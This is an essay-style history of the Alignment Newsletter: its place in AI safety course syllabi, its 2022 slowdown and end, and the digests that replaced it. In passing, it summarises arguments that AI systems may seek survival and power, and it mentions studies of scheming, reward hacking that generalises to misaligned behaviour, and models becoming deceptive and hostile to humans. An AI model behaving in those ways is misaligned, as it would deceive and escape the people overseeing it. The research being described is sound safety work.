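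A beginner could learn Drexler's main idea from this post in a few minutes. *Comprehensive AI services*, a topic page on the EA Forum, recommends it as "a very clear summary". The post is incomplete, though, because Shah concentrated on the report's early chapters. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai pressed him on a later section about defending the world against dangerous agents, then asked which parts of the report to reread. Shah skimmed the table of contents and drew up a list. The summary had not settled the argument even for an expert, but it had made the report easier to approach.

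The syllabus seems to have used all three summaries to let interested participants learn about long works that the course did not otherwise teach. Participants had about two hours a week for reading, which was too little for any of the originals. The required readings on the same list include another writer's summary of CHAI's research agenda, so these three were not optional simply because they were summaries.

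They also include Shah's essay "Will humans build goal-directed agents?", in which he examines why people might build AI systems that pursue long-term goals, such as for economic efficiency, and asks whether other designs could do the same work. The essay is part of a series that Shah (2019) continued in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. The list therefore included Shah's own arguments in the core readings, but his summaries of other people's arguments only as extras.

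Later versions relied on the newsletter even less. By late 2021, *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* listed Holden Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report, which was now a core reading. The archived version from late 2022, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, kept Karnofsky's summary in the core and had no newsletter items in any week's core or further readings. It had also dropped Drexler's report and Russell's book from those readings, so it no longer needed summaries of them.

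Ngo still used other people's explanations. For infra-Bayesianism, he chose a 45-minute overview by another writer, although Shah had summarised the subject at length. Ngo may have preferred pieces written to stand alone over entries in a digest for researchers. The further readings still included Shah's own research, such as a paper on AI systems that learn the wrong goal from a correct specification.

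*First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022) introduces Ngo as the designer of the course. He had started writing summaries for Shah's newsletter more than two years before he offered to create it, which may be how he came across some of the summaries. But he had also worked at DeepMind and written his own introduction to the risks of AGI, which became a core reading, so his connection to the newsletter doesn't prove that it shaped the course.

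Other reading lists used the newsletter in similar ways. One on AI governance, from about 2021, lists Shah's summary alongside Cotra's report under further reading. Towards AGI's *Alignment and Safety*, a course page from 2025, still lists the Alignment Newsletter among ten courses, surveys and books. It links to the newsletter as a whole without suggesting where to start, and the latest issue is from July 2022.

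## What was lost when it stopped, and what replaced it

Shah never announced that he was closing the newsletter. It slowed down, paused for more than five months, resumed for two issues and stopped. He and his contributors had published 145 issues by the third anniversary in April 2021, nearly one a week. The last 28 took another 67 weeks, or about one every 17 days.

Most of the slowdown came at the end. According to the dates in Shah's podcast feed, a new issue still came out roughly every 11 days until AN #171 on 23 January 2022. Only two more appeared in the next six months, AN #172 on 5 July and AN #173 on 21 July.

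In issue #172 of the Alignment Newsletter, titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", Shah told subscribers that he had been really busy and was "a bit tired of writing it". He meant to start again, though he didn't think he could commit to a weekly schedule. The rest of the issue listed jobs, prizes and other notices that he should have passed on earlier but whose deadlines were still open. Subscribers had presumably missed others whose deadlines had already passed.

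Readers seem to have been glad to see the newsletter return. In Shah's index on LessWrong, AN #172 has 54 points, more than all but three of the other numbered issues and well above the median of 21 for the 27 issues before it. The issue contained no research, so people were probably voting for the newsletter's return. The EA Forum's page on Shah's newsletter gave it over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, about the same as the previous December, though inactive readers often never unsubscribe.

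AN #173 returned to the usual format, including the closing invitation to send feedback. Shah gave no hint that it would be the last. His EA Forum profile still says he writes up recent work in the newsletter, and his index, which ends at AN #173, still calls it a weekly publication.

Shah paused the newsletter because he was busy and tired, but he does not seem to have explained publicly why he stopped after July. His job at DeepMind alone does not seem to explain it, since his entry on the EA Forum already described him as a DeepMind researcher in April 2021, and he published 28 more issues after that. By December 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he was head of AGI safety and alignment there.

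Nobody else kept the newsletter going because, although other people could assemble and send the emails, only Shah was still regularly writing them. Most of the contributors had stopped contributing by 2021, and Shah wrote every entry in the last two issues.

### What subscribers stopped getting

AN #171, the last issue before the break, opened with two long written debates that few people would have had time to read in full. In one of them, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how hard alignment is. Shah reduced Yudkowsky's case to four steps:

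1. AI will keep improving until it either destroys the world or helps someone carry out a "pivotal act" that stops careless developers from doing so.
2. Either outcome takes plans with enormous effects, and the simplest way to get such plans is to build a system that forecasts consequences and searches for ways round obstacles.
3. Developers select for systems that can do this, but the selection does not determine what the plans are for, and most goals give a system reasons to survive and gain power.
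4. None of the solutions people have suggested gets round this.

Ngo answered that people might build AI systems that help with alignment research without making long-term plans in the real world, or that only describe plans for humans to carry out. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to help that much would almost certainly be dangerous already. Even if a system only described plans, he thought the plans themselves would be dangerous, because people could follow them without understanding where they led.

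Shah agreed that this kind of planning was a major reason for worry but was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought Ngo's partial measures would at least raise the level of intelligence at which the problem became fatal. He also thought a system might well end up with good enough goals without much effort, and he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects. He wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more time on whether a safe AI could do better alignment research, because he suspected much of the disagreement depended on this.

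The other debate was between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, over whether AI progress would be abrupt. Shah thought they were mostly talking past each other, so he left out their replies to each other and summarised each view separately. Readers did not depend on him for a summary of Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo because, as he pointed out, other people had also written one. His newsletter added a working researcher's judgement and brought it to people who might not have looked for the debate.

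In October 2022, three months after AN #173, Apart Research launched a weekly series of safety updates as videos, a podcast and a newsletter. It argued that alignment research had grown significantly in two years, and that existing resources either favoured particular topics or had not been kept up to date. Apart named the Alignment Newsletter among these resources and noted that it had produced only three issues that year. Apart had a reason to stress the gap because it was promoting its own alternative, but its list of ways to follow the field supports the complaint. The list has six newsletters and channels, plus eight feeds, forums and chat services, including Twitter, Discord servers and Slack groups. For someone starting out in late 2022, the sources were about as scattered as they had been in early 2018.

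Apart's series restored some of the breadth with much less depth. The October issue gave several paragraphs to Katja Grace's arguments against the usual case for AI risk and included a reply to them, but most other research got a sentence. John Wentworth's post on prediction markets got one line on their possible use for alignment, whereas Shah had given Wentworth's essay on translation two paragraphs and an opinion. Apart kept its coverage short on purpose because it thought that existing newsletters already went deep and that nobody was covering each week's events.

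Apart also listed the risks of its project, including that it might stop and that its past existence would then deter others from replacing it. It promised to announce any closure so that others could step in. Shah had worried about something similar before launching his own newsletter, but it ended without a notice. *Newsletters*, an Alignment Forum page by Multicore and Shah last updated in September 2020, still calls it the most prolific newsletter on LessWrong. There is no evidence that this discouraged anyone from starting a replacement. Apart was still sending a weekly digest in 2023, by then on issue 28, though an EA Forum commenter later thought it might be on hiatus.

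### The newsletters that followed

How much the end of Shah's newsletter mattered depends on whether the field still needed a single digest. One view is that it did, and that nobody has since combined broad coverage, regular opinions and a searchable archive. The other is that the field had outgrown the format, and that specialised newsletters and courses could serve its subfields better.

The last two issues give the second view some support. They advertised jobs at three organisations that Shah described as new, and AN #173 mentioned 19 roles at Anthropic alone. No one person was going to read everything a field of that size produced. Shah had already stopped trying, so by 2022 the newsletter had already lost the breadth that people might miss.

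Specialisation had also begun before the newsletter ended. Dan Hendrycks, who had covered robustness for Shah, started the ML Safety Newsletter (MLSN) in 2021. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, said in *MLSN #8* that it wanted to report experimental work on safety in a form "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". In AN #167, Hendrycks had urged alignment researchers to welcome this audience. MLSN also explains the subjects it covers. The eighth issue defined mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to work out how a model performs a task, down to the level of its parameters, before describing a paper that did this for a small language model.

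The *ML Safety Newsletter* has been much less regular than Shah's. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 18 issues in about five years, compared with Shah's 173 in a little over four. It lapsed for a time and then revived, with five issues between about mid-2025 and early 2026. Hendrycks now writes it with Alice Blair.

CAIS publishes news far more often than research. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) lists 18 issues between the start of the year and mid-November, as many as the research newsletter had published in its whole run. Their titles cover cyberattacks, model releases, a dialogue between the United States and China, and the US midterm elections. Only one title, on AI wellbeing, mentions research. The newsletter offers readers interested in policy more than Shah's did, but a researcher who wants a new training method would need to look elsewhere.

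Two people have taken on choosing papers. AI Safety at the Frontier's *Paper Highlights, November '24* (2024) covered only papers, not posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Its author recommended it to people who mainly followed the forums and might miss outside research. In Shah's 2021 survey, readers had most valued finding such research through his newsletter. The author puts one paper first each month, and in November 2024 chose a framework for arguing that an AI system is not scheming against its developers and is safe to deploy.

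Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AGI alignment at Google DeepMind, sends out a weekly digest called AI Safety Papers, which is separate from Gooen's search site of the same name. Dotiwalla puts the findings in the headlines. Part of one from August 2025 reads "reward hacking harmless tasks generalizes to misaligned behavior". In Shah's terms this is an advertisement, and a beginner would first have to learn that reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Dotiwalla was still publishing weekly in 2026, with items on monitoring coding agents and on measuring how far AI can automate its own development.

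| Newsletter | Run by | Frequency | What it offers | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Newsletter | Dan Hendrycks and Alice Blair | Irregular | Explanations of empirical research | Early 2026 |
| Apart's updates | Apart Research | Weekly | Short notes on research, news and opportunities | 2023 |
| Alignment paper roundups | Quintin Pope | Weekly at first | Reviews of papers, later grouped by theme | Apparently ended |
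| AI Safety Newsletter | Center for AI Safety | Every two to three weeks | News and policy | November 2026 |
| AI Safety at the Frontier | One blogger | Monthly | A leading paper and research highlights | February 2025 |
| AI Safety Papers | Xerxes Dotiwalla | Weekly | Findings in headline form | 2026 |

Most of the newsletters in the table favour papers or news, so forum posts are the research most likely to be missed. This is a problem for agent foundations, which researchers discuss almost entirely on the forums. Another series summarised posts from the EA Forum and LessWrong, but *Hiatus EA and LW post summaries* announced a break expected to last about four to six months. It suggested several alternatives, including the Nonlinear Library, which uses AI to read aloud every post above a certain score. Posts are therefore selected by votes, and listeners hear the whole post instead of a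 summary.

### Opinions and the archive

Other sources replaced the newsletter's news and paper selection fairly well. They only partly replaced its explanations: the ML Safety Newsletter explained some papers, and courses such as AGI Safety Fundamentals taught the basics. Chatbots can now also explain a paper on request, but the reader has to know which paper to ask about.

Regular opinions have been harder to replace. Choosing a paper of the month is a judgement, but it shows readers only what the editor liked. Shah also gave his doubts about work he covered, as he did with Wentworth's essay. None of the digests still running seems to have made a labelled opinion a standard part of its entries. Researchers criticise each other's work in forum comments and on Twitter, but readers have to find that criticism separately. The loss is smaller than it looks, because Shah kept his harshest criticism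 out of the public issues.

The spreadsheet has no obvious successor. The newer publications keep archives, but these list whole issues by date instead of individual papers. Shah's database is still useful for work up to July 2022, but it has nothing later. For example, it doesn't include the finding that models trained to write insecure code can develop deceptive tendencies and hostility to humans in general. AI Safety at the Frontier (2025) chose this result as its paper of the month for February 2025.
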